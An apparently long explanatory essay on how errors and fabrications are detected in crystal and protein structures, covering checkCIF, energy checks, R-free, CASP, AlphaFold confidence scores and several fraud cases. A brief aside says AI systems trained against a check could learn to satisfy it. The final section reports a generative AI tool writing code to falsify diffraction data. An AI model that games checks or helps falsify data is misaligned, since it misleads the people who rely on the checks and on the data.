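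Raymond and Girolami are convinced that the rhodium is silver. The carbon rings bind tightly to metals and seldom come off in mild reactions, yet here they were missing. Nobody has described another compound in which rhodium has only two neighbours, while silver forms many. X-rays can't easily distinguish the two metals because their atomic numbers, 45 and 47, are so close. Their atomic masses differ by only about 5%, so the elemental analysis couldn't distinguish them well either. Identifying the metal would have required a test for the metal itself.

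The original claim remains in the literature, and the chemists published the structure again in 2014. The case against it is strong but rests on precedent, which would also count against the first genuine compound of this kind. Analysing the metal in a fresh sample would provide better evidence than either side's expectations.

The second case involves symmetry. In 1983 a team described an iron atom bonded to four carbon rings in a flat rectangle, with angles of 61 and 119 degrees between neighbouring bonds. An iron atom in the proposed chemical state should have had four angles of 90 degrees, and the 61-degree angle was about 20 degrees smaller than the smallest comparable angle in any other compound of this type. Two carbons supposedly not bonded to each other were also only 2.09 ångströms apart.

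The team had chosen the wrong space group. A crystal's symmetry removes certain reflections from its diffraction pattern, and the team had failed to notice some of these absences. The correct space group starts from the same short list of atoms but generates the rest of the crystal differently. In 1998 Jefferis and Girolami published the corrected structure, with angles of exactly 90 degrees. The compound also turned out to have two hydrogens attached to the iron, one above and one below the plane, which put the metal in a different chemical state.

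Checking programs are good at finding symmetry that an author has missed. This error was rarer, because neither adding symmetry operations to the reported space group nor removing them would give the true one. An expert could see that the angles were absurd without knowing where the mistake was.

Hand-picked cases like these don't show how common such errors are. Raymond and Girolami think a skilled person with good data has almost no chance of making a major error, while an unskilled person with bad data is rather likely to make one, but they give no figures. Retractions are a poor guide too, because many wrong structures are never even corrected. CCDC's *Trustees’ report and financial statements* (2023) counts 738 structures retracted by the end of that year, about 0.06% of the database.

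### Checking structures by their energy

To measure the errors that remain, researchers need a check different from the ones the structures have already passed, such as one based on energy. In a correct structure, the atoms should sit close to a local energy minimum, an arrangement in which any small movement raises the energy. A program can calculate the force on each atom in a published structure and move the atoms until the forces almost vanish. If the structure is right, the atoms should barely move.

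Van de Streek and Neumann introduced this check in 2010 for single crystals and extended it to powders in 2014. They calculated the energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method in quantum mechanics. Fňukal's *Program for automatic checking of crystal structure solution results based on comparison* describes free software for the same job. Tests on neutron diffraction structures, proven fakes and a random sample from the database showed that the method could pick out the fakes, and raised doubts about some of the random sample.

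DFT typically takes hours or days per structure, which is too slow for screening a database. In *The use of machine learning interatomic potentials for the verification of experimental* (2026), a team in Prague replaced it with a machine-learned model that approximates DFT. The model was trained on more than 27 million artificially generated crystal structures with DFT energies and forces. It took an average of 35.5 seconds per structure on the team's fastest processor.

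The team started with 1,371,757 database entries and kept 216,919, about a sixth. It left out metals, salts, disordered structures, powder data, large unit cells and anything published before 2005, along with entries the database had already marked as having errors. These filters would have removed nearly every case in Raymond and Girolami's review, so the results apply to the easier part of the database.

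The team looked for two kinds of change after the atoms had moved. The first was a bond forming or breaking. Two atoms counted as bonded if the distance between them was less than the sum of their standard radii plus 0.4 ångströms. The second was a root-mean-square displacement of more than 0.25 ångströms among the non-hydrogen atoms. For comparison, the model's results differed from DFT by an average of 0.07 ångströms on 20 reliable structures.

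The bond pattern changed in 1,867 structures, and in 1,400 of these the change involved hydrogen. Another 3,331 kept their bonds but had large displacements. Together, the two groups make up 2.4% of the sample.

A flagged structure may be wrong, but the model may also be wrong, so the team inspected some of the cases by hand. It went through all 467 bond changes that did not involve hydrogen and the 165 structures with displacements above 1 ångström. It also inspected the first 100 of the 1,400 hydrogen cases. Grouping its detailed categories gives these totals:

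| Verdict | 632 most serious cases | 100 hydrogen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real error in the structure | 447 | 35 |
| False alert | 143 | 40 |
| Another reading is possible | 0 | 24 |
| Fault in the database's labels or classification | 17 | 1 |
| Unexplained | 25 | 0 |

About 71% of the most serious cases were therefore real errors, and all had passed the earlier checks. In 331 of the 447, the author had left out hydrogen atoms whose positions could nearly always be inferred from the geometry or the difference map. Only 15 had the wrong element. In several of those, silicon had been recorded as sulfur, and a search of the whole database for the same impossible arrangements found 23 more structures in which this mistake was certain or highly probable.

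Some real errors are small but have a large effect on the calculation. In one structure, the calculation moved the atoms by 1.66 ångströms because three hydrogens pointed in unrealistic directions. After the Prague team turned the hydrogens towards their likely partners, the movement fell to 0.09 ångströms.

The false alerts came mostly from gaps in the model's training. Of the 143 false alerts, 104 involved chlorine, bromine or iodine, and the training data had few examples of the unusual bonds that bromine and iodine form. The model also reproduced a known flaw in the version of DFT it was trained on, which makes charged groups look too stable. In one crystal it moved a hydrogen to create an H₃O⁺ ion. The team refined the structure again using the original data and found the hydrogen in its published position, and a better version of DFT gave the same position.

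The team expected the same flaw to explain another set of cases, in which the model moved a hydrogen from an acid group to a nitrogen atom. But when it re-refined the original data for two of them, the model's placement was right and the published one wrong in both. The team counted all 15 cases of this type in the hydrogen sample as real errors. That seems reasonable, but two re-refinements are weak evidence for the other 13.

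The team identified 482 errors, which is 0.22% of the sample, or about one structure in 450. If 35% of all the hydrogen cases are real errors, the figure rises to about 0.43%. The team did not systematically inspect the 3,166 structures with displacements between 0.25 and 1 ångström, and if all of those were wrong too, the total would be about 1.9%. The true total could be higher still, because the method does not flag a wrong structure that happens to sit near an energy minimum.

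For many of the flagged structures, the original data were no longer available, and sometimes the article wasn't either. In those cases, the team had to use a more accurate DFT calculation to decide whether the structure was correct. This is a weaker check than going back to the measurements, because it tests one calculation against another.

### False alarms and better habits

Many crystallographers complained when journals brought in checkCIF. Fanwick recalls that they found it hard to generate the files and to understand and correct the errors it reported. Some of the irritation was fair, because a correct structure can return a long list of alerts when the crystal diffracts weakly or there is no good way to correct for absorption. An author who has to explain many harmless alerts may start to treat the replies as paperwork, and a referee may start to skim them. Trusting validation too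 much is at least as dangerous. Fanwick points out that people came to assume that if the crystallography had passed validation, the chemistry must be right as well.

Fanwick still thinks the checks were vital because they stopped many questionable structures before publication and alerted authors to problems in their work. Fanwick is an experienced crystallographer but gives no numbers. CSD Communications, which are deposited without refereeing, offer some indirect support. They have about as many alerts as journal structures, but should have more if authors fixed problems only when a referee insisted. Many authors now seem to clean up their files unprompted, although the prolific experts among the depositors may account for much of this.

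A tidy file can still come from an author who worked only on the alerts that required a response. The missing hydrogens fit that explanation, because checkCIF may flag them with only a level G alert, and Clegg responds in writing only to levels A and B. Some of the 331 incomplete structures may have triggered that level G alert before entering the database.

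## Held-out data, blind tests and confidence scores for protein structures

Authors can run checkCIF as often as they like before submitting a file, so they can keep adjusting a model until the alerts stop. This doesn't work if they can't see the evidence that the model will be compared with. A held-out check sets part of the evidence aside until the producer has committed to a claim, then compares the claim with that evidence. Protein crystallographers have checked their own models this way since the 1990s, and a contest called CASP does the same for computer-predicted structures.

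### The free R factor

A protein model is easier to overfit than a model of a small molecule. A protein has thousands of atoms, and its crystals usually diffract weakly, so there are few reflections for each parameter the software can adjust. Refinement then starts to fit the random errors in the measurements. This overfitting lowers R without bringing the model closer to the truth.

In 1992, Axel Brünger proposed guarding against overfitting by setting aside a random sample of the reflections, usually 5 to 10%, before refinement and never using it to adjust the model. R-work is the R factor for the reflections used in refinement, and R-free is the R factor for the reserved ones. A change that only fits noise lowers R-work but doesn't help the model predict the reserved reflections.

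R-free is normally higher than R-work even for a good model. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, use a formula for the ratio that a finished refinement should reach if only random errors remain:

R-free / R-work = √[(1 + aN/f) / (1 − aN/f)]

Here N is the number of atoms, f is the number of reflections, and a is the effective number of independent parameters per atom. For an invented protein with 2,000 atoms, 20,000 reflections and a = 2, aN/f is 0.2 and the expected ratio of R-free to R-work is √1.5, or 1.22, so an R-work of 0.22 should go with an R-free of about 0.27. Suppose the crystallographer then adds 300 water molecules that are not in the crystal, and R-work drops to 0.19. The formula accounts for the extra atoms and gives an expected R-free of 0.24. If R-free is still 0.27, the model has not improved, despite the lower R-work.

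During the coronavirus pandemic, laboratories released over 2,000 structures of the virus's proteins and their complexes within a few months. A group of specialists, the Coronavirus Structural Task Force, checked them with programs and examined selected cases by hand. The R values were about as good as those of other structures in the Protein Data Bank, but errors were common. Gao and colleagues conclude that R-free "does not guarantee an error-free model".

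R-free can miss local errors partly because it is a single number for the whole structure. Every atom contributes to every reflection, so one wrong atom among thousands barely changes it. One model of a viral enzyme that cuts RNA contained a magnesium ion whose neighbours formed a tetrahedron, when they should form an octahedron. The bonds were also far too weak for magnesium. Gao and colleagues think a water molecule is more plausible. A magnesium ion and a water molecule each have ten electrons, so X-rays hardly distinguish them. The reserved reflections distinguish them no better than the others do, because they come from the same crystal. R-free also offers little protection against fabricated data, because anyone who invents the reflections also invents the reserved ones.

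Held-out data can also become a less independent test with repeated use. Crystallographers see R-free as they work, and someone who tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest R-free is gradually fitting to the held-out data.

Errors can also spread from one structure to the next. The first model of a SARS polymerase, the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA, came from electron microscopy, which produces a density map directly and has no R-free of this kind. The model assigned the wrong amino acids to positions near one end of the chain. Gao and colleagues count at least 12 later structures that used this model directly or indirectly as a template. The error survived in all of them, even when sharper maps could have exposed it, so the later structures were not independent confirmation of the first. The depositors corrected most of the entries after the task force published the problem.

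### The Protein Data Bank's validation report

The Protein Data Bank publishes each structure with a validation report that covers some of the problems R-free misses. For an X-ray structure, the summary shows R-free and four measures of local problems: atoms that are too close together, unusual twists in the protein's backbone, unusual side-chain shapes, and amino acids that fit the electron density poorly. The report also lists the individual amino acids that have problems.

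Each measure comes with two percentile ranks. One compares the structure with all X-ray structures in the archive, and the other with those of similar resolution, meaning a similar level of detail in the data. A structure at the 60th percentile for backbone twists does better than 60% of the comparison group. The second rank is needed because even a skilled crystallographer can't get as good a structure from a crystal that gives less detailed data.

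Some of these measures are better evidence than others. Refinement programs pull bond lengths towards standard values, so normal bond lengths are weak evidence that a structure is correct. The programs usually don't do this to the backbone twists, so those twists can serve as a rough held-out check. But a percentile only ranks a structure against its peers, and Gao and colleagues say that few structures in the archive are entirely correct. They also cite an estimate that 99% of the archive's users have never deposited a structure, so most users probably can't spot the errors themselves. The archive was also used heavily to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein prediction program.

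### Blind prediction in CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists tried for decades to predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. They could test a method on known structures, but they could also tune it to those structures, knowingly or not, and then report excellent results.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, removes that option. It has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for structures they are about to solve or release, and publish only the sequences. Teams submit their predictions before the experimental structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the structures, and CASP (2026) bars them from competing in the parts they judge.

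For single proteins, the usual score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages.

AlphaFold2 entered the contest in 2020, when the best prediction for each target had a median score above 90. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) say that AlphaFold2 "largely solved" the problem for single proteins. Its predictions were often about as accurate as experiments. This result was far more convincing than a score on known proteins would have been because, according to *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), AlphaFold's training structures went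 up to April 2018 and the contest's answers were not public when the teams submitted.

Some proteins can switch between two folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a test in which AlphaFold methods generated about 300,000 structures for 92 such proteins whose alternative folds were in the training data. The methods succeeded for 35% of them. For proteins outside the training data, they succeeded in one case out of seven. Seven is a small sample, but AlphaFold's predictions also sometimes contradicted strong evidence in its input sequences, which suggests that it was partly reproducing structures from its training data.

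*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) found a similar gap for the newer AlphaFold 3. On one type of chip, the model's top-ranked prediction succeeded for 70.0% of all 60 targets but only 61.5% of the 39 released after the training data ended. That works out at 24 of the 39 newer targets and 18 of the 21 older ones. On another chip, the figures were 28 of 39 and 18 of 21. The newer targets may have been harder, which weakens the evidence for memorisation, but a user who saw only the older targets would still have expected too much.

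### The newest results

In the 2022 round, predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, became much more accurate as teams adapted AlphaFold to them. In 2024, scores for single proteins barely changed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions were already as close to the experimental structures as errors in the experiments allow. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the teams missed no target's fold. Large proteins were still difficult. Of the 21 units whose best score was below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 amino acids.

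Results outside single proteins were uneven:

| Type of target in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Protein complexes | The best predictions scored about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | The standout group still did poorly on three of eight |
| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, good enough for a chemist about half the time |
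| RNA | Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available |
| Molecules with several shapes | Five partial successes among ten targets |

Small-molecule predictions have since improved. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark of proteins with small molecules bound to them.

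The 2026 contest concentrated on these weak areas, and its results came out at the end of November. In the first news report of them, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, from the Chinese agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate. The article gives ranks but no accuracy scores. A first place could mean a breakthrough on antibodies or a narrow win among weak predictions, so we can't tell from the ranks whether the plateau of 2024 is over.

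### Confidence scores

CASP tests a method on a limited set of targets, but a biologist usually wants to know about a protein whose structure nobody has solved. For such a protein, AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of its own prediction using pLDDT, its predicted score on an accuracy measure called the local distance difference test.

The test checks whether each part of a protein has the right surroundings. For a given atom, it takes the true distances to all other atoms within 15 ångströms and calculates what share of them the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four shares. If an atom has 40 such distances and the model reproduces 30, 36, 38 and 40 of them at the four tolerances, the shares are 75%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and the score is 90. Unlike GDT_TS, the test doesn't require laying one structure over the other.

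During training, the true structure is known, so the software can calculate this score and train part of the network to predict it. For a new protein, the network predicts the score without the true structure. AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a predicted score, called pLDDT, between 0 and 100, and values above 90 indicate very high confidence. Because the score is local, it can be high when two halves of a protein are each correct but wrongly positioned relative to each other. A separate score called pTM, which *CONFIDE* (2025) describes as a global assessment, covers the overall arrangement.

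In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaFold's confidence against experimental data. They compared predictions with both the published models and the electron density from crystals. Including the density made this a better test than using the models alone, because a published model is itself an interpretation of the density.

Many AlphaFold predictions matched the density very closely. But even those with the highest confidence had errors about twice as large as those in high-quality experimental structures, according to Berkeley Lab, where some of the team worked. About 10% of the highest-confidence predictions had very substantial errors, which made the affected parts useless for detailed work such as drug design. One illustration shows a nearly perfect prediction, a distorted one and an incorrect one, all with very high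 confidence. Some of the disagreement arises because the AlphaFold version they tested didn't account for bound molecules, ions or the conditions in the crystal.

An error rate of one in ten is serious for a drug designer but tolerable for someone comparing the rough shapes of many proteins. It also applies to only one version of one program. Newer studies have tested the scores' uses more precisely, and the scores are best at ranking predictions. In the 2024 contest, organisers gave teams about 8,040 predictions per target and asked them to pick out the most accurate. On the 24 single-protein targets where the choice mattered, the prediction picked by AlphaFold2's own score was typically only about 0.02 below the best available, on the distance test's scale of 0 to 1. The better independent methods fell short by about 0.05.

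General-purpose AI systems don't have this ability by default. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave protein sequences to coding agents, which write and run their own programs. With access to databases, the agents predicted structures reasonably well, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

Confidence scores can still be high when predictions for unfamiliar targets are wrong. *Exploring AlphaFold 3 for CD47 Antibody-Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) looked at one antibody from a family with no structure in the Protein Data Bank. In 53 of 81 sets of predictions, AlphaFold 3 attached the antibody to its target the wrong way round, nearly always with high confidence scores. This single case doesn't show how often such failures happen.

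A high score is also not the probability that a prediction is right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) compares ipTM, a score for how well two chains fit together, with DockQ, which measures how closely a predicted contact surface matches the experimental one. A DockQ of at least 0.23 counts as acceptable, 0.49 as medium and 0.80 as high quality. The same ipTM value can't be the probability of passing each threshold, because fewer predictions pass the stricter ones.

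Their remedy is to look up what happened to earlier predictions with similar scores. If 75 of 100 earlier predictions with an ipTM near 0.8 turned out to be acceptable and 30 were of high quality, a new prediction with that score has a 75% chance of being acceptable and a 30% chance of being of high quality. The actual method, isotonic regression, fits a curve through such results and requires that the chance never falls as the score rises. This turns the scores into probabilities without changing how the predictions rank.

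The curve didn't transfer well. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted it to a general collection of complexes, then applied it to 304 complexes from AlphaFold's public database. At the acceptable and medium thresholds, it did worse than treating the raw score as a probability. Fitting a new curve to about 30 complexes from the database was enough to improve on the raw score by one standard measure of calibration, but this required experimental structures for the same kind of target.

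### Where the answers come from

Checking AlphaFold has depended on laboratories that keep solving new structures experimentally. The program learned to estimate its own accuracy from its training data, CASP showed that its predictions were accurate for proteins it had not been trained on, and later experimental structures showed which confidence scores to trust. Without experimental structures, researchers would have no independent check on even a very high pLDDT.

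A small number of experimental structures can test a much larger number of predictions. In 2024, 56 experimental groups provided 101 targets, which were used to assess over 128,000 submissions, or more than 1,200 per target. Outside the contest, the CAMEO service scores prediction servers every week, and in one week it used ten targets to assess 101 models. An experimental structure is expensive, but it can test every method that attempted the same protein. How far the result applies to a method's other predictions depends on how closely they resemble the target.

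The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of training data is the most likely reason that predictions of RNA structure are so poor. The shortage also leaves fewer known structures to test predictions against, which makes the remaining errors harder to measure. Molecules with several shapes have the same problem. The organisers wanted a larger and more representative set of them for 2024 but only partly succeeded in finding one.

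The experiments are also becoming less independent of the predictions. To recover the missing phases, crystallographers often start from a similar known structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked as the starting point after every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. This speeds up the experiments, but phases from a predicted model can bias the density map towards that model. The measured intensities remain independent of the prediction, so a crystallographer who looks for mistakes can still use them to find one.

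Good predictions may also weaken the case for doing experiments. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (Read, Baker and colleagues, 2023) argues that experiments are still necessary. If laboratories stopped solving the proteins that AlphaFold seems to predict well, nobody would find the one in ten that it predicts wrongly with high confidence.

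## Checks against honest error and checks against fabrication

checkCIF and R-free work best when the author wants the right structure. People who make an honest mistake don't know they have made it, so they leave the evidence in the file. Someone who fabricates a structure can look for that evidence and remove it before submitting. A test's record against mistakes therefore says little about how well it would do against fraud.

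A single file may not show whether an error was deliberate. Clegg (2021), in *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts*, describes a manuscript whose authors had mistaken a nitro group for a carboxylic acid and three fluorines for hydroxyl groups. The model contained impossible hydrogen bonds and failed the Hirshfeld test, which compares the movements of bonded atoms. Clegg treats this as an ordinary mistake, but other chemists have made very similar swaps on purpose, with the same kinds of problem.

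### Real data with the wrong atoms

In January 2010 *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, an IUCr journal that published several thousand structures a year, announced the retraction of 70 papers, most of them from 2007. One group at Jinggangshan University in China had produced 41 of them, and another group there the other 29. According to Retraction Watch's *Crystal myth*, the authors took a genuine set of reflections, usually for a compound whose correct structure had already been published, changed one or more atoms in the model, and reported the result as a new compound. They used one set of reflections for 18 structures.

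The most common trick was to replace one metal with another. A copper atom has 29 electrons and a zinc atom has 30, so the swap makes R only slightly worse. The authors usually also changed the unit cell by less than 4% and deleted some reflections, which made the reuse harder to notice.

Changing the cell also changed the bond lengths, because a CIF gives atomic positions as fractions of the cell edges. Clegg points out that if the fractions and edges don't match, the molecule is distorted even though the fit to the data can look excellent. Suppose a genuine copper compound has a copper–nitrogen bond of 2.00 ångströms and a benzene ring with bonds of 1.39. Stretching every edge by 3% turns these into 2.06 and 1.43. If the forger leaves the cell alone, the metal–nitrogen bond keeps the length that suits copper, which may be wrong for the metal the forger has substituted.

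Ton Spek discovered the fraud while testing new versions of the journal's checking programs on back issues. Some papers triggered Hirshfeld alerts he could not explain and had odd distances between the metal and its neighbours. He found that the authors had swapped the metals and that several structures came from the same data. The editors then searched for other papers by the same authors. Toine Schreurs, also at Utrecht, had written a program that compares two reflection files, and for every problem structure it found another with identical data. The three whole numbers that identify each reflection stay the same when someone edits the cell edges, so those edits could not hide the copying from a direct comparison. Two honest measurements would never match exactly, because each has its own random errors.

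The routine checks in 2007 judged each submission separately, so a data set could pass many times under different names. Co-editors rejected other suspicious submissions but attributed the problems to incompetence or honest mistakes. That was reasonable for any one paper, since a mistake is usually more likely than fraud. The evidence of fraud came from comparing papers. Larsen (2010), then the IUCr's president, admitted in *Letter from the President* that crystallographers had regarded the thorough checking by the union's journals as protection against fraud.

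The follow-up investigation also found honest errors. About a year later the journal retracted 11 more papers, by other authors who had assigned the wrong atoms or knew too little about crystallography. The managing editor of the IUCr journals told Retraction Watch that these errors were "most probably unintended". *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* dates the journal's fabricated structures to roughly 2004 to 2011, a longer period than the first announcement covered.

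Even when a check raises a strong alert, a forger may be able to blame an honest mistake. *Validation of experimental molecular crystal structures with dispersion-corrected density functional theory calculations*, the 2010 paper that introduced checking by energy, applied the method to 20 of the retracted organic structures. The atoms moved by about 0.50 ångströms, twice the limit that the Prague team later used, so the published structures were clearly wrong. But according to the paper, the forgers could have blamed a few misplaced hydrogens, a common and forgivable mistake.

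### Invented protein data

The Section E authors at least started from real measurements. In two protein cases, the crystallographer invented the measurements as well.

In 2006 *Nature* published three structures of C3b, an immune protein, in a single issue. One came from Piet Gros's group at Utrecht and another from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. According to Grant's *Crystallographer faked data*, Gros's group soon noticed huge gaps between the layers of molecules in the Alabama structure. The group and independent colleagues also found unrealistic contacts between atoms and no sign of solvent in the data.

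The missing solvent was especially telling. Protein crystals contain a lot of disordered liquid solvent, which weakens the reflections at the lowest angles. Reflections calculated from the protein atoms alone don't show this weakening.

Gros and colleagues published their concerns in *Nature* in 2007. The university asked the crystallographer, H.M. Krishna Murthy, for the underlying data, but an expert panel could not trace the source of the problems from what Murthy supplied. In December 2009 the university concluded that twelve entries in the Protein Data Bank were fraudulent. Murthy denied misconduct. In 2018 the US government's Office of Research Integrity found that Murthy had falsified or fabricated eleven protein structures, which appeared in twelve entries and nine papers from 1999 to 2006. It found that Murthy had also falsified or fabricated the reflections for six of the eleven.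 The government barred Murthy from federal contracts and grants for ten years.

The oldest of these structures had been in the literature for about a decade. They came under suspicion because a rival group had solved the same protein and knew what to expect. Gert Vriend, who helped analyse the structures, told Grant that it "did require an expert to read from the numbers" that something was wrong.

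Removing the entries took even longer. Under the policy of the wwPDB, the partnership that runs the Protein Data Bank, such an entry stays in the archive until the journal retracts the paper or a government agency publishes a formal report. The RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch, removed five entries after four journals retracted the papers. The other seven stayed until the Office of Research Integrity asked for their removal in April 2018, more than eight years after the university's announcement. *Nature* didn't retract the C3b paper until 2016, and two of its authors did not support the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016). The policy protects scientists from losing an entry over an accusation, but it can also leave users of the archive exposed to suspect entries for years.

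The other invented structure was a birch-pollen allergen, published in 2010. Rupp came across it during a routine search of PDB_REDO, a public database that re-refines Protein Data Bank structures with newer software (*Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model*, 2012). The allergen's reported R-work was 0.273, which is unremarkable for data with so little detail. PDB_REDO had lowered it to 0.126, and Rupp lowered it further, to 0.019. Real protein data of this quality never fit a model so well. R-free also fell, from 0.298 to 0.040, because the reserved reflections were invented too.

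Rupp found several other signs that someone had calculated the data from a model:

- The solvent was missing, as in the C3b data.
- The measurements were far too precise. In real experiments, errors in the instrument rarely let an intensity exceed about 30 times its own uncertainty, even for the strongest reflections. Near the limit of useful data, the average ratio is about 2. The allergen data had an average above 20 there.
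- Some atoms were missing from the data as well as the model. Crystallographers sometimes switch off an atom in a model because they can't see it clearly. The real atom still scatters X-rays and usually leaves a faint trace. In the allergen, the electron density vanished at the switched-off atoms, including three in the protein's backbone, and then reappeared at atoms further along the side chains.

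According to *Response to Detection and analysis of unusual features in the structural model* (2012), the editors contacted the allergen paper's authors on 9 February 2012. Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud* records that the Protein Data Bank removed the entry that month. The crystallographer later confessed and lost their job, and the *Journal of Immunology* retracted the crystallographic results in April 2013.

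Rupp also compared the solvent signal across about 40,000 Protein Data Bank entries. The C3b and allergen structures stood out, but so did two entries whose depositors had uploaded calculated reflections by mistake. The test can identify calculated data but not how they came to be deposited. The best way to find out is to ask for the original measurements, which an honest depositor should be able to produce easily. The two mistaken entries now have corrected files. Rupp considers the original diffraction images the most convincing evidence an accused author could offer.

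### The paper mill

A paper mill is a business that manufactures research papers for people who need publications. In 2022 David Bimler, who investigates suspicious research under the name Smut Clyde, posted a preprint linking about 800 papers from 2015 to 2022 to a single mill. Chemistry World reported that the authors were doctors at Chinese hospitals who needed papers for promotion. Bimler had noticed clues that required no crystallographic test: recycled images, peculiar phrases and references to irrelevant papers. Another such clue was that, in eight of the papers, graphs of how a sample loses weight on heating were strikingly similar when laid over one another.

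CCDC (2025) found 992 structures linked to the papers. It added a note to each saying the structure was under review. Retraction Watch's *Crystallography database flags nearly 1000 structures linked to a paper mill* (2022) called this note an expression of concern. The CCDC also contacted every publisher involved. The results as of 15 December 2025 were as follows.

| Outcome | Structures | Share |
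|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 686 | 69% |
| Reviewed, with no current concerns about the data | 39 | 4% |
| No final decision from the journal | 267 | 27% |

The CCDC kept the unresolved structures in the database but removed their three-dimensional coordinates. Users can still find them by name or formula, but their bond lengths don't enter the statistics that the CCDC's software uses to judge other structures. This is sensible because fabricated geometry could otherwise make later fabrications look normal.

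By December 2024, the mill accounted for 672 of the 1,002 retracted structures in the database, so one outsider's preprint had led to about two-thirds of the retractions. There was much less evidence in the structures' own data. By November 2023, the CCDC had found 36 linked entries whose reflections were almost identical to those of another entry with a different formula, as in the Section E frauds. It said entries without reflection data were especially hard to assess. It has no specific concerns about the data for most of the 267 unresolved structures. Some of these may be genuine structures in dishonest papers, and others may be forgeries good enough to escape detection.

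### How long detection took

| Case | Published | Exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section E papers | Mostly 2007 | By January 2010 | The journal retracted the first 70 papers at once |
| Alabama structures | 1999–2006 | 2007–2009 | The last seven entries left the archive in 2018 |
| Pollen allergen | 2010 | By February 2012 | The journal retracted the results in 2013 |
| Paper mill | 2015–2022 | 2022 | 267 of 992 structures were unresolved in December 2025 |

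Honest errors can last just as long. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, examines wrong structures of proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. The first appeared in 2001, but other researchers did not publish evidence of serious errors until 2006. That evidence led to the retraction of five papers. Jeffrey traces the errors to faulty methods.

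Deposited reflections mattered in most of these cases. Spek and Schreurs needed them to show that the Section E data were identical, and Rupp needed them to recognise that the allergen data were calculated. When Larsen wrote in 2010, many journals still did not require reflections for small-molecule structures. The Protein Data Bank made them mandatory only in January 2008, after all the Alabama papers had appeared.

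### What forgers can learn from public checks

Forgers can see what public checks require and, like any author, can rerun checkCIF until a model passes. (AI systems trained against a check could learn to satisfy it without any intent to deceive.) Forgers can also learn from exposed frauds what to avoid. Rupp's article in effect lists the features that fake protein data need, and its supplementary spreadsheets show how to imitate the allergen's false uncertainties. Sylvain Bernès, a crystallographer who often comments on suspicious papers, told Chemistry World that software for fabricating diffraction data is widely available and that checking a structure takes longer than faking one.

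The main reply is that forgers can satisfy the tests that exist when they submit, but the file stays in the archive, where people can apply new tests to it for decades. The Section E authors changed their unit cells, but comparing the reflections directly still exposed them. Comparison between entries is especially hard to prepare for if a forger reuses data, because any copy in the archive can expose the fraud.

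Researchers are still developing new tests. In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, Song, Law and Cheng (2026) used AI agents to propose and test about two million candidate rules for inorganic crystals, of which eight survived. One compares the lengths of an atom's bonds with its expected charge, so a violation can indicate that the atom was assigned the wrong element. Song and colleagues report that the rules identify falsified structures of the kind found in 2010.

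On a benchmark, the strictest set of rules caught 87.9% of artificially damaged structures but also rejected 17% of genuine ones. The damage was crude, such as compressing a crystal by 15 to 30% in one direction or swapping positive ions with negative ones. A forger who relabels copper as zinc moves no atoms, so the 87.9% does not measure how much fraud the rules would catch. With so many false alarms, the rules are better for choosing which files to examine than for accusing anyone. *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials for Evaluating the Veracity* (2026) extends retroactive testing to the Crystallography Open Database, a free archive of more than half a million structures, using machine-learned energy models because checking so many entries by hand would be too slow.

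Retroactive testing is a good but incomplete answer to the objection. It works only if the evidence is in the archive and someone tests it again, which may happen years after other scientists have relied on the result. We also know only about the forgers who got caught, and several of them were careless. Using one data set 18 times makes a forgery easier to detect, as does leaving the solvent out of a protein crystal. A patient forger could calculate fresh data for each structure, add realistic noise and choose an ordinary compound that nobody has a reason to examine. Such a structure would bring little fame, but it would be enough for a paper mill's customers, who only need a publication.

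### AI-made diffraction data

Generative AI reduces the time and effort needed to falsify data convincingly. In *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI*, Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen (2025) asked a generative AI tool for code to alter diffraction data. In well under an hour they had a reusable program that deletes the peaks of an unwanted second substance and fills the gaps with believable background noise, so an impure powder would look pure. Altering data this way is easier than inventing an entire experiment, and the remaining peaks are real measurements.

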